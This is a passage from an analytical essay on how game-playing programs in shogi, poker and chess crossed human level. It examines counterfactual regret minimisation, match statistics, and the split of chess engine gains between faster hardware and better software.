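Hoki released Bonanza's source code to other competitors in 2009. Takizawa has no doubt that shared code brought in new developers and quickly raised the standard of play. In the 2011 championship, 5 of 37 entrants used Bonanza's code, including the winner, Bonkras. About a quarter of entrants used it each year from 2013 to 2015.

The timing only partly supports Takizawa's claim. Takizawa says programs had been improving rapidly since about 2005, four years before the release. Other teams had also learned the method from Hoki's publications. *Learning of Evaluation Functions by Game Records in Shogi* describes a strong program that Kaneko and Yamaguchi had already trained with more than 20,000 features of their own.

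At the 2009 championship, a few months after the release, three teams that had never finished near the top took the first three places. Kaneko credited better software, because the hardware had hardly changed in a year, and reported that programs with learned evaluations had beaten the hand-tuned ones. The published code, the published method or both could explain that result.

Floodgate's games go back only to about 2008, so its ratings cannot show whether the pace changed, but the later pace looks fast. Habu was between 540 and 755 points stronger than Shimizu, depending on the method. If Akara was only Shimizu's equal in 2010 and programs matched Habu four years later, they gained 135 to 190 points a year, around three times the long-run rate in chess. Akara was probably stronger than Shimizu, however, and every extra 100 points in 2010 would lower the estimate by 25 points a year.

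The code seems to have helped more people build good programs, but there is little sign that it caused the speed-up. Learning had not put Bonanza far ahead of its rivals either. After winning in 2006, it came fourth in 2007 and third in 2008, behind programs that had been competing for years.

### Between chess and Go

The dates give these crossing times. The first row starts with the first program because nobody recorded when programs reached beginner level.

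| Stretch | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program to amateur dan | late 1974 | 1990s | 15 to 25 years |
| Amateur dan to professional | 1990s | March 2013 | 13 to 23 years |
| Professional to champion (society's statement) | March 2013 | February 2015 | about 2 years |
| Professional to champion (match with the Meijin) | March 2013 | April 2017 | 4 years |
| First program to champion | late 1974 | 2015–17 | 40 to 42 years |

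The last stretch, from professional to champion level, took shogi programs two to four years, compared with seven to nine years from grandmaster to champion in chess and five to 19 months from professional to champion in Go. The shogi figure is probably too low, because it counts from March 2013, when active professionals first agreed to play, and programs may have been good enough earlier. Bonkras's developer rated the best programs in 2011 as equal to lower or middling professionals, and in 2012 Watanabe put them at 4 dan, the entry grade for professionals. Counted from 2011, the stretch took four to six years. Ten years passed between Watanabe's narrow win and Satō's defeats.

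Shogi programs passed the professionals without deep neural networks. Bonanza evaluated positions with a weighted sum. The deep-learning results came later, with AlphaZero's win over the shogi engine Elmo in late 2017 and the small, fast networks that spread from shogi to chess. In April 2015, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI, 2015) described shogi programs as level with professionals and Go programs as still at amateur 5 or 6 dan, because Go was much harder. Two years later, Ponanza beat the Meijin and AlphaGo beat the world's top Go player within two months of each other.

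Shogi also tests Christiano's view that AlphaGo's jump was large because computer Go had been neglected. Computer shogi was a small field too, and a chemist won its championship with a spare-time project. Yet it had no jump as large as AlphaGo's, so neglect alone is not enough to cause one.

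## Poker: crossing human level without a common rating

Unlike chess, Go and shogi programs, which have long series of ratings or ranks, poker programs have only a handful of matches against professionals, played years apart and in different variants of the game. Judging by those matches alone, programs twice went from losing to winning, once within a year and once in under two years. For one variant, researchers can also measure how far each year's program was from perfect play, and progress on that measure was mostly steadier.

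All the matches were Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages, and the players bet in four rounds. Bets have a fixed size in limit games, while in no-limit games a player can bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips. The two-player limit game has about 3 × 10^14 decision points. The two-player no-limit game has more than 10^160, comparable to Go.

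### Separating skill from luck

The best move in chess depends almost entirely on the current position, whereas the right bet in poker depends on what the opponent probably holds, which a player has to infer from the opponent's earlier bets. A good player must also be unpredictable, because if someone bets heavily only with strong cards, opponents will fold to those bets.

The number of hands needed to distinguish skill from luck depends on the poker variant. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) puts the standard deviation of one hand of two-player limit poker at about 5,000 mbb. Detecting an edge of 50 mbb/g, which professionals consider sizeable, then takes about 38,000 hands at 95% confidence. No-limit results vary far more. At the level of variation in *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), detecting the same edge would take nearly 900,000 hands.

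Duplicate deals remove some of the luck. Two people play as a team against two copies of the program in separate rooms, and the cards a human gets in one room go to the program in the other. Johanson's figures imply that this cuts the number of hands needed to about a quarter.

A statistical method called AIVAT removes more of the luck. It uses an estimate of what each possible hand is worth in each situation. If a new card raises the program's estimated winnings by two big blinds more than the average card would have, AIVAT subtracts two big blinds as luck. It corrects for the program's own random choices in the same way. These corrections average to zero, so they don't bias the result even when the estimates are poor. In DeepStack's matches, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so about a fortieth as many hands were enough for the same precision.

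Exploitability is the average amount a strategy would lose to an opponent who knew it completely and responded perfectly, so unlike a win rate, it does not depend on which opponent a player faces. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against a random player but loses every round to someone who always plays paper. A strategy with zero exploitability is part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players take turns as dealer, nobody can beat such a strategy on average.

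### Counterfactual regret minimisation

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) says that every competitive hold'em program of at least the previous six years had used some version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). CFR builds on a rule called regret matching. After each round, a player works out how much better each action would have done than the player's actual strategy, and adds the difference to that action's running total, called its regret. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets.

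The table applies the rule to rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss.

| Round | Chance of rock, paper, scissors | Opponent plays | Total regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | rock | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | scissors | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | paper | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 |
| 4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | | |

In round 2 the player chooses paper and loses a point. Rock would have won, scoring 2 points better, and scissors would have drawn, scoring 1 point better. Adding these to the earlier totals gives 2 for rock, 1 for paper and 0 for scissors, so in round 3 the player picks rock two times in three. By round 4 the opponent has made each move once and the player returns to an even mix, which is the equilibrium strategy.

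CFR uses this rule at every decision point in poker:

1. Two copies of the program play each other, choosing at random to begin with.
2. At each decision, the program calculates what every available action would earn on average, given how both copies currently play. It weights each situation by how often the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there if the program itself were trying to reach it. This "what if" weighting is the counterfactual part.
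3. It adds the differences to the regrets and updates its probabilities by regret matching.
4. It repeats the process many times and averages the strategies from all the rounds.

In two-player poker, this average approaches an equilibrium without learning from human games. But the program has to store regrets for every decision point, so in large games programmers shrink the problem by treating similar hands as identical and allowing only a few bet sizes, a technique called abstraction.

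### Limit hold'em, 2003 to 2015

Researchers were working on poker programs by about 1970. As late as 1997, Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote of solving full-scale poker that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so". PsOpti4, the first competitive program to approximate an equilibrium in limit hold'em, dates from 2003.

In July 2007 the University of Alberta's Polaris played 4,000 hands against the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. It won one of the four matches, drew one and lost two. A year later an improved version played 6,000 hands against seven limit specialists, including Matt Hawrilenko, whom many professionals regarded as the best in the world. Polaris won three matches, lost two and drew one. According to the results posted by the university's poker group, CPRG (2008), the humans won the first of these matches by only 25.5 big blinds, and a lead of 25 would have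 counted as a draw.

None of the ten results was statistically significant. Overall, Polaris lost about 10 mbb/g in 2007 and won about 33 in 2008, with margins of error of about 80 and 70. Johanson, who worked on Polaris, later reanalysed the hands with an unbiased method that also counts the other cards Polaris might have held while betting the same way. By this measure, Polaris was ahead in all four matches in 2007, by about 50 mbb/g on average, and was ahead by about 60 across the five 2008 matches for which data survive. So Polaris was probably already the better player in 2007, and the apparent swing was mostly luck.

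Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) provide the closest thing to a rating history in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*. They measured how exploitable earlier programs were and how much each lost to Cepheus, their nearly perfect player. The table gives both in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g).

| Program | Year | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 2003 | no data | 75 |
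| Polaris | 2007 | 276 | 26 |
| Polaris | 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean | 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean | 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean | 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 1 | 0 |

Polaris improved only slightly between its two public matches, which is further evidence that luck decided them. The size of the jump to Cepheus depends on which of the two measures is used, as it did with AlphaGo. Exploitability halved about every 21 months from 2007 to 2012, and at that pace the step from CFR-BR to Cepheus would have taken nine years instead of two. Programs' losses to Cepheus, however, had been shrinking by between four and five mbb/g a year, so eliminating the last eight or nine took about as long as expected.

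Cepheus used a faster version of CFR that resets negative regrets to zero, so that it plays a previously bad action again as soon as that action does well. In the rock-paper-scissors example, this would give scissors a one-in-four chance in round 3 instead of none. The calculation ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, or 900 core-years (a core-year is one core running for a year), and reached an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g.

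Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a human lifetime is too short to show that Cepheus is imperfect. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years gets through about 61 million hands. Luck still leaves an uncertainty of

1.64 × 5,000 / √61,000,000 ≈ 1.05 mbb/g

in their average result, which is more than a perfect opponent could expect to win.

Results against Cepheus also give a rough idea of where people stood on this scale. Visitors to a website played more than 3.5 million hands against it. Bowling and colleagues ranked those who had played at least 500 hands on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half, so that lucky streaks would not count. The top fifth lost 87 mbb/g and the bottom fifth 225. PsOpti4's loss of 75 therefore suggests that a program matched good amateurs by 2003, four or five years before Polaris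 matched professionals. The error on that figure is 24 mbb/g either way, and no comparable result shows when programs reached beginner level.

### No-limit: from Claudico to Libratus

In April and May 2015, Carnegie Mellon University's Claudico played four leading specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em: Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Jason Les and Bjorn Li (Ganzfried, *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, 2015). Claudico lost by 91 mbb/g. Even after 80,000 hands with duplicate deals, that margin was only on the edge of statistical significance (*Search in Imperfect Information Games*, 2021).

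Claudico relied on abstraction, which reduced the game's 10^160 situations to about 10^14. Moravčík and colleagues tested leading abstraction-based programs against a simple opponent that knows the program's strategy and assumes nobody will bet again after its own next move. It beat them by more than 3,000 mbb/g, four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Human opponents don't know the program's strategy, but they can discover some of the same weaknesses over thousands of hands.

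According to Communications of the ACM, the Carnegie Mellon team scrapped Claudico after the defeat and started again. Its successor, Libratus, calculated new strategies during the hand, as did DeepStack, which was built mainly at the University of Alberta. DeepStack did this at every decision, usually looking ahead only to the end of the betting round, and used a neural network to estimate what every possible hand would be worth after that. Libratus followed a precomputed plan early in the hand and solved the rest in detail from the third betting round. Overnight, it also worked out responses to bet sizes that its opponents often used but its plan did not include.

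DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries in November and December 2016. It won by 492 mbb/g, or 486 with AIVAT, which narrowed the margin of error from 220 to 40. Eleven of the professionals played all 3,000 hands they were asked to play, and ten of them lost by statistically significant margins. Martin Sturc, who did best of the eleven, finished 515 mbb/g ahead in chips but lost by 70 when measured with AIVAT, which was not statistically significant.

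Libratus beat four specialists by 147 mbb/g over 120,000 hands in January 2017 (p = 0.0002). *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm's paper on that match, objects that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game. Weaker players certainly inflated DeepStack's average, since the four opponents who did best against it, among those who finished, lost only 70 to 170 mbb/g, similar to the specialists' loss to Libratus. DeepStack may therefore have been good enough to beat specialists too, but nobody arranged that match.

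### Six players

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing. If players independently pick strategies from different equilibria, the combination may not be an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm therefore judged their six-player program, Pluribus, only by its results.

In 2019 Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at poker, facing five at a time from a pool of 13. It then played another 10,000 hands in which five copies faced one human, either Chris Ferguson or Darren Elias. The table's margins for DeepStack and Pluribus are adjusted for luck, and the last column gives the computing used to prepare each program's strategy where a figure is available.

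| Program | Game | Professionals | Hands | Margin (mbb/g) | Significant? | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2007 | two-player limit | 2 | 4,000 | −10 | no | – |
| Polaris, 2008 | two-player limit | 7 | 6,000 | +33 | no | – |
| Claudico, 2015 | two-player no-limit | 4 | 80,000 | −91 | borderline | – |
| DeepStack, 2016 | two-player no-limit | 33 | 44,852 | +486 | yes | 175 core-years and half a GPU-year |
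| Libratus, 2017 | two-player no-limit | 4 | 120,000 | +147 | yes | about 1,700 core-years |
| Pluribus, 2019 | six-player no-limit | 13 | 10,000 | +48 | yes (p = 0.028) | about 1.4 core-years |
| Five copies of Pluribus, 2019 | six-player no-limit | 2 | 10,000 | +32 | yes (p = 0.014) | as above |

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. Its margin of 48 mbb/g has a standard error of 25, and its lead over Ferguson alone was not statistically significant. But computing Pluribus's strategy cost only about $144, according to Brown and Sandholm, while Fortune (2019) reports that Libratus needed 15 million core-hours on a supercomputer, about 1,200 times as much computing as Pluribus.

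### How sudden was it?

Between May 2015 and January 2017, Carnegie Mellon's result against specialists improved by 238 mbb/g. Unlike the swing in Polaris's results, this improvement was real. Both matches were noisy, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 120 to 360 mbb/g, but even 120 is more than twice what professionals call a sizeable edge. Kim and Les played in both matches, so a change of opponents is unlikely to explain the gain.

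The improvement looks smaller in games between programs. Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8, the strongest program of 2016, by 63 mbb/g. Without its calculations during play, it lost to the same program by a statistically insignificant 8. Part of the gap between 63 and 238 may be progress from Claudico to Baby Tartanian8, but Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its nearest rivals by only 12 and 24, so that probably doesn't explain all of it. Games between programs exaggerate progress against people in chess, but they may have understated it in no-limit poker, because the new programs had fixed weaknesses that people exploited and other programs didn't.

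The lack of regular ratings made the change look more abrupt. Claudico's match was the first of its kind, so nobody knows how badly a program would have lost in 2010 or 2013. Research groups also tend to stage expensive matches when they think they could win, so results against professionals begin when programs are already close to professional level. In limit hold'em, where yearly measurements exist, the program lost in public and later won, although it had barely changed in between.

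Programs had to reach human level again in each new variant, though they started from a more advanced position each time. They took about five years to get from PsOpti4 to a win over limit specialists, another eight and a half to beat no-limit specialists, and two and a half more to win at six-player poker. Measured from the first professional match in each variant, the crossing took one year in limit, 20 months in no-limit and no time in six-player. Measured from PsOpti4, the three crossings took five, 14 and 16 years, and measured from the earliest research, they took nearly four to five decades.

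The gap of eight and a half years between limit and no-limit poker makes it hard to infer a crossing time for general ability from a single game. People carry much of their skill from one form to the other, and Laak played against both Polaris at limit and DeepStack at no-limit. For programs, allowing bets of any size turned a nearly solved game into one that needed new methods.

### Language models at poker

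Specialised programs have kept improving since 2019. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) presents a commercial program that can play several formats and outperforms Slumbot, a former winner of the annual computer competition. Other developers can test their programs against it online at two-player no-limit. A shared opponent like this could eventually provide the regular measurements that poker has lacked.

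General language models are harder to place. *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025) found that they could come close to strong specialised programs in a set of card games including no-limit hold'em, though they took longer over each move. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports expert-level poker from language models without extra training or help from a solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium strategies.

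Small samples can make such comparisons meaningless. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), nine language models each played 100 hands against Slumbot. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, came first with a win rate of 2,785 mbb/g, about 19 times Libratus's margin over the specialists. GPT-5 won only 120 mbb/g. If the results varied as much from hand to hand as in DeepStack's matches, the margin of error on each score was about 4,700 mbb/g, so none of the nine scores differed significantly from zero. The software also checked or called on a model's behalf whenever it could not read the model's answer, which happened in more than half of one model's decisions.

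## How much of the gain came from faster hardware

Chess engines got faster computers and better software over the same years, so a rating history alone cannot show how much each contributed. Experiments that run new engines on slow computers, or old engines on fast ones, can separate the two. They suggest that hardware supplied roughly two thirds of the gain up to master level, about half in the decades after that, and about a third between 2013 and 2021. Some software gains also depended on fast computers, so progress relied on hardware more than these shares imply.

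### What a doubling of speed is worth

In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of Belle that differed only in search depth against each other and found that each extra ply, or level, of search added about 200 points. This rule held for ratings between 1400 and 2000, but the gains began to shrink above that. Levy and Newborn, whose figures Grace uses, estimated that a program has to run six times as fast to search one level deeper. A sixfold speedup is about 2.6 doublings, so at 200 points per level, each doubling of speed was worth about 77 points.

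The factor of six comes from how chess programs search. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so examining every continuation would multiply the work by 35 at each level. Alpha-beta search avoids most of this work by dropping a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined. Regan explains that at best this reduces the number of positions to about the square root of the full count, and the square root of 35 is about six.

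Searching d levels deep therefore takes about N = 6^d positions. If each level adds 200 points, then

rating = constant + 200 × log N / log 6 = constant + 77 × log₂ N

and the rating rises by the same amount every time N doubles. If computers double in speed every two years, that comes to about 39 points a year, in a straight line. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) explains the nearly straight rise of chess ratings in this way. Computers improved exponentially, but the number of continuations also grows exponentially with depth, and the two roughly cancel out.

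Levy and Newborn found that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained 200 rating points for each extra level of search that faster hardware allowed, which would mean that better software added almost nothing. Grace finds that implausible because most of those programs were already rated above 2000, where Thompson had found that each extra level added fewer points. Something other than depth must therefore have produced the rest of the gain.

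Later tests also show the gain shrinking as thinking time grows. In Schröder's *Experiments*, Stockfish 9 played against itself with twice as much thinking time on one side. The extra time was worth 109 points when the side with less time had 15 seconds for 40 moves, but only 45 when it had 20 minutes. The second figure comes from just 100 games. Stockfish's developers report on their test results page, *Useful data*, that eight times the thinking time was worth 218 points in games of about a minute a side. Running the search on eight processor threads gained only 179, because dividing up a search wastes some of the work.

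Chess enthusiasts often use a rule of thumb of 60 points per doubling in speed. The Deep Blue team planned on 200 points for every tenfold increase, which is the same rate. In Go, a 2008 study cited by Grace found gains of around 100 points per doubling for two programs, MoGo and the weaker FatMan. This means a program won about 65% of its games against a copy with half the computing power. Here too, each further doubling was worth less.

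| Program and test | Points per doubling |
|---|---|
| Belle, 1970s, rated 1400 to 2000 | about 77 |
| Deep Blue team's planning figure | 60 |
| Stockfish 9, 40 moves in 15 seconds | 109 |
| Stockfish 9, 40 moves in 20 minutes | 45 |
| Stockfish, one-minute games, eight times the time | 73 |
| MoGo and FatMan at Go, 2008 | about 100 |

Most of these numbers come from self-play, so the gain against varied opponents is probably smaller. If each doubling of hardware speed added fewer points than the one before, rating growth from faster hardware alone would have slowed. Chess ratings instead kept rising by about 50 points a year for decades, so software must have contributed a growing share.

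### A new engine on an old computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke, who wrote the blog posts on Stockfish's scaling mentioned earlier, tested how well a modern engine would play on old machines. He limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, from 2016, could examine, and had it play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and older engines. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level of 2850 at a speed that Hippke matched to 68 million instructions per second, slightly less than the 70 million that a 486 desktop computer from 1994 could execute.

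Hippke uses the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which computers are already fast enough for a task but the software is not yet good enough. He estimated the overhang in chess at a factor of 100 to 1,000, meaning that the programs of the time needed that many times as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to play equally well.

In 2021 he redid the analysis for *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using Stockfish's measured speed on old processors. The date for Kasparov's level moved from 1994 to 1997. Home computer programs actually reached that level in about 2006, so the overhang was about ten years rather than the 15 or so in the first version. Some ratings from the second analysis follow.

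| Positions examined per move | Stockfish 8's rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Halving the number of positions lowered the rating by 14 points at the top of the range and 335 at the bottom. The individual steps are noisy, since Hippke played only 100 games for some of them, but the loss per halving clearly grows as the number of positions falls.

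The revised date may be too late. Hippke's figures imply that Stockfish 8 needs to examine about 85,000 positions a move to play at 2850, and he dates that level of play to when a home computer could examine roughly that many per second. But Kasparov and Deep Blue had an average of three minutes a move for the first 40 moves. By Hippke's measurements, a 386 computer from 1989 could examine 1,000 positions a second, or 180,000 in three minutes, enough for a rating of about 3000. If the ratings hold at such low speeds, the overhang was closer to 17 years than ten.

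Memory could reduce that estimate, because Hippke gave Stockfish the same amount throughout, but the effect is probably small. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 15.1 lost only 48 points in one-minute games when its table of stored positions shrank from 64 megabytes to one. A slow computer also examines fewer positions, so it fills less of the table.

More importantly, nobody could have developed Stockfish 8 on the computers of the 1990s. Regan notes that programmers now set the weights in an evaluation function by massive testing. Schröder dates this change to about 2011 or 2012, when programmers began playing 10,000 to 20,000 or more very fast games to check whether a change helped. Some of the apparently unused capacity of old computers therefore comes from the computing power that developers later used for testing.

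Even so, the result partly supports the view that engines could cross human level suddenly. In 1997 the best program for home computers was rated about 2400. Stockfish 8 would have played at 2850 or better on a similar machine, so better software alone could have taken chess programs from below grandmaster level to champion level. Progress was gradual because programmers found the necessary improvements one at a time over about 20 years.

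A small match in 2014 shows how much chess software had improved since 2006. The chess writer Albert Silver (2014) reports in *Komodo 8* that he heard two strong players say engines had improved only because computers had become faster. He ran Komodo 8, a new engine, on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading engine from 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times as fast. Komodo won four games and drew two.

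A 5–1 score corresponds to a lead of 280 points. At 60 points per doubling, Shredder's faster computer gave it an advantage of about 340 points, so the result suggests that eight years of software progress added around 620. Six games are too few for a precise estimate, and Shredder may not have made full use of a processor newer than the program. But a rating list on equal hardware also shows a gap of about 500 points between Komodo 8 and the slightly older Shredder 9.

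### An old engine on a new computer

Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* measured how much more computing power Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older engine needed about 32 times as much, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. The newer software therefore improved play as much as a 32-fold increase in computing power would have, which is called a compute-equivalent gain of 32.

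Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast over the same period, going from 10 million to 78 million positions a second. With eight times the computing power, Stockfish 3 made up 189 points of its deficit. Hippke divided that by the total gap between the versions, which was 379 points on a list of many engines and 631 in the developers' self-testing. He concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of progress in computer chess and software explained the rest.

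That division gives the wrong share. The 379 points separate the two versions on equal hardware, so they measure software progress alone. Total progress also includes what the faster hardware added:

hardware's share = 189 / (189 + 379) = 33%

With the self-testing figure, hardware's share of the gain is 189 / (189 + 631), or 23%. Hippke's published 50% is a different quantity, the fraction of the software gap that eight years of hardware progress could have closed.

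The larger gap of 631 points fits his results poorly. Eight times the computing power is three doublings, and 32 times is five. If the first three doublings closed 189 points of a 631-point gap, or 63 each, the last two must have closed the other 442, or 221 each. That is more than three times the gain from each earlier doubling, although later doublings usually add less. With a gap of 379 points, the last two would need to close only 95 each.

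Hardware's share can also be calculated from doublings instead of ratings. Hardware contributed three doublings and software the equivalent of five, so hardware's share was 38%. About a third is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2013 to 2021. The true share might be slightly lower, because newer processors get much of their speed from extra cores, which engines do not use with full efficiency. Hippke's games also lasted 30 seconds or less, and longer games could give a different result.

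The experiment also shows how unreliable it can be to convert ratings into computing power. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) treats a rating gain of ΔE as an efficiency gain of exp(ΔE/142.987), which counts every 99 points as a doubling. By that formula, Stockfish's 631 points of self-tested progress equal an 83-fold efficiency gain. At 60 points per doubling, they equal a gain of almost 1,500-fold, whereas Hippke directly measured a 32-fold gain.

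### Software that needs bigger computers

A newer engine may do well partly because its designers built it for faster machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano therefore divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He wanted to know how quickly software might improve if AI greatly increased the amount of research. Improvements that work on any computer matter most to that question, because more research would not by itself supply faster machines.

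Two matches would separate the three parts:

1. The old engine plays on a computer from its own time, and the tester finds how little computing power the new engine needs to match it.
2. The new engine plays on a modern computer, and the tester finds how much computing power the old engine needs to match it.

In Christiano's example, the new engine needs 1% of the old computer's power to equal the old engine's play in the first match, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's power to equal the new engine's play in the second. The new software is therefore 100 times as efficient at the old level of play and 10,000 times as efficient at the new level. The extra factor of 100 comes from adaptation.

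He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of the experiment. It would have to use the same amount of memory as old machines had and leave out opening books and endgame tables, which developers may have used large computers to produce. Hippke suggested running 1997 and 2021 engines on computers from both years. His Rebel 6 match was a step towards this, but from the two engines' listed ratings he expected only one draw in about 2,200 games. Measuring the gap would therefore have taken far more computing than he had.

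His published results cover parts of both matches, but with different engines. His table allows a rough estimate for the first. Stockfish 8 needs to examine about 17,000 positions a move to equal the best home program of 1997, which ran on a 200 MHz Pentium. If we scale up Hippke's figure for a slower Pentium, that computer could have examined about three million positions in three minutes. Stockfish 8 therefore needed less than a hundredth of that computer's power. The second match is still missing, because his test of Stockfish 3 covers only eight years and begins long after 1997.

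Stockfish's developers have made a similar comparison over a shorter period. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much thinking time to equal Stockfish 17 in games of about ten seconds a side, and about 16 times as much in games of about a minute a side. The 16-fold figure is an extrapolation, because Stockfish 17 still led when Stockfish 14 had eight times as much thinking time, the largest advantage in the published results. The improvement from Stockfish 14 to 17 was thus equivalent to more than twice as large a multiple of computing power in the longer games.

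One likely reason is that newer versions ignore more of the possible continuations. Suppose the number of positions examined grows by a factor of b per level in the old engine and by a smaller factor c in the new one. At depth d, the old engine examines (b/c)^d times as many positions, so the new engine's advantage grows with depth. In the developers' test from the starting position, Stockfish 10 needed about seven times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 20, 21 times as many to reach depth 30, and 338 times as many to reach depth 49. These ratios overstate the gain in strength, because an engine that skips more moves searches less thoroughly at a given depth.

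Language models may show the same dependence on scale. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made their training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main improvements from that period and could account for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

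Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that help more at larger scales. The transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, needed 7.9 times less computing power than its predecessor to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. At 2023 levels of computing power, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also considers whether algorithms improve faster at larger scales, but has too little data to test this.

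Researchers may have found such improvements because they were working with ever larger computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers this as another possible explanation for the results from language models, and it also applies to chess. Stockfish's developers test their changes on modern processors, and few people try to write the best possible program for a 386. Christiano noted that his first match would underestimate software progress for this reason.

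The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If good new algorithms inherently need more computing power, software progress will stall soon after hardware stops improving. If researchers looked for improvements that suited the computing power they had, they could keep finding gains on the same machines with enough effort. The chess experiments don't show which explanation is right, because nobody has put as much effort into engines for slow computers as into engines for fast ones.

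### Hardware's share of the whole rise

Grace estimated in 2013 that hardware had produced about half of the gains in both chess and Go, but warned that the chess figures were very noisy. The Go estimate was based on the shrinking gain from each doubling of computing power. It predates AlphaGo, and the hardware AlphaGo used during play explains only part of its jump in rating.

The 303-point jump in the Swedish chess ratings in 2008 came from both a new computer and a new engine. The computer accounts for about 120 of those points, or 40%. It had twice the processor speed of the old one, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Doubling the speed once and the cores twice makes three doublings, so each was worth at most 40 points in games against a pool of different engines.

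Hippke's processor speeds allow an estimate over a longer period. Stockfish 8 could examine 1,000 positions a second on a 386 from 1989 and about 71 million on a leading desktop processor from 2021, which is 16 doublings in 32 years. At 40 to 60 rating points per doubling, faster hardware added 20 to 30 points a year, or 40 to 60% of the long-run gain of about 50 points a year. This agrees with Grace's figure of one half.

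Hardware probably mattered more before then. Thompson, Ge and Manso found that the computing power of chess programs grew by an average of 38% a year from 1957 to 2019, doubling about every 2.2 years. At Belle's 77 points per doubling, that growth would have added about 36 points a year, or about two thirds of the roughly 54 points a year that the best machines gained on their way to master level.

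| Period | Basis of the estimate | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 to early 1980s | Belle's gain per doubling | about two thirds |
| 1989 to 2021 | speed of home computers | 40 to 60% |
| 2008 jump | average gain on the new machine | about 40% |
| 2013 to 2021 | Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13 | about a third |

The shares come from different methods, so the decline is less certain than it looks in the table. But we would expect a decline if each doubling of speed adds less to an engine's rating as engines get stronger.

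*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives a much higher figure. (Neil Thompson is not the Thompson who built Belle.) It uses ratings and computing power for 31 chess programs and 104 results from computer Go. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points in chess and 246 in Go, or about 73 and 74 per doubling. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go.

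The 88% includes much of the gain from better software, because chess programs improved in both hardware and software over time and the comparison accounts only for computing power. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by pointing to experiments in which more computing power improves results, but those experiments usually find a smaller effect. At the Deep Blue team's figure of 200 points per tenfold increase in computing power, hardware would explain about 28 of the 37.6 points a year that chess programs gained in Thompson and colleagues' data, or roughly three quarters. At 40 points per doubling, it would explain about half.

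The 88% figure still helps show how chess engines would have progressed without faster computers. They would have missed the direct gain in speed, and also the software improvements that help only a program searching millions of positions. The 33% figure for 2013 to 2021 counts all such improvements as software, while the 88% figure counts many of them as hardware. The slowdown in chess progress on fixed hardware would be somewhere between the two, and narrowing the range would require the second of Christiano's matches.

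## How much came from search and how much from learning

Chess software can improve by searching more efficiently or by judging positions more accurately. Chess engines passed the best humans with evaluation functions written by hand, and learned evaluations replaced these only later. Go programs needed both a new search method and learned networks to do the same. When several teams tested trained programs with the search switched off, ratings fell by about 300 to 2,100 points. In most cases the remaining strength still comes partly from search, because the networks learned from the results of earlier searches.

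### Alpha-beta search

Engines such as Stockfish evaluate each move by the opponent's best reply, on the assumption that each side will choose the move that is best for itself. The engine scores the positions at the end of each line with its evaluation function, then works backwards, keeping the highest score where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is.

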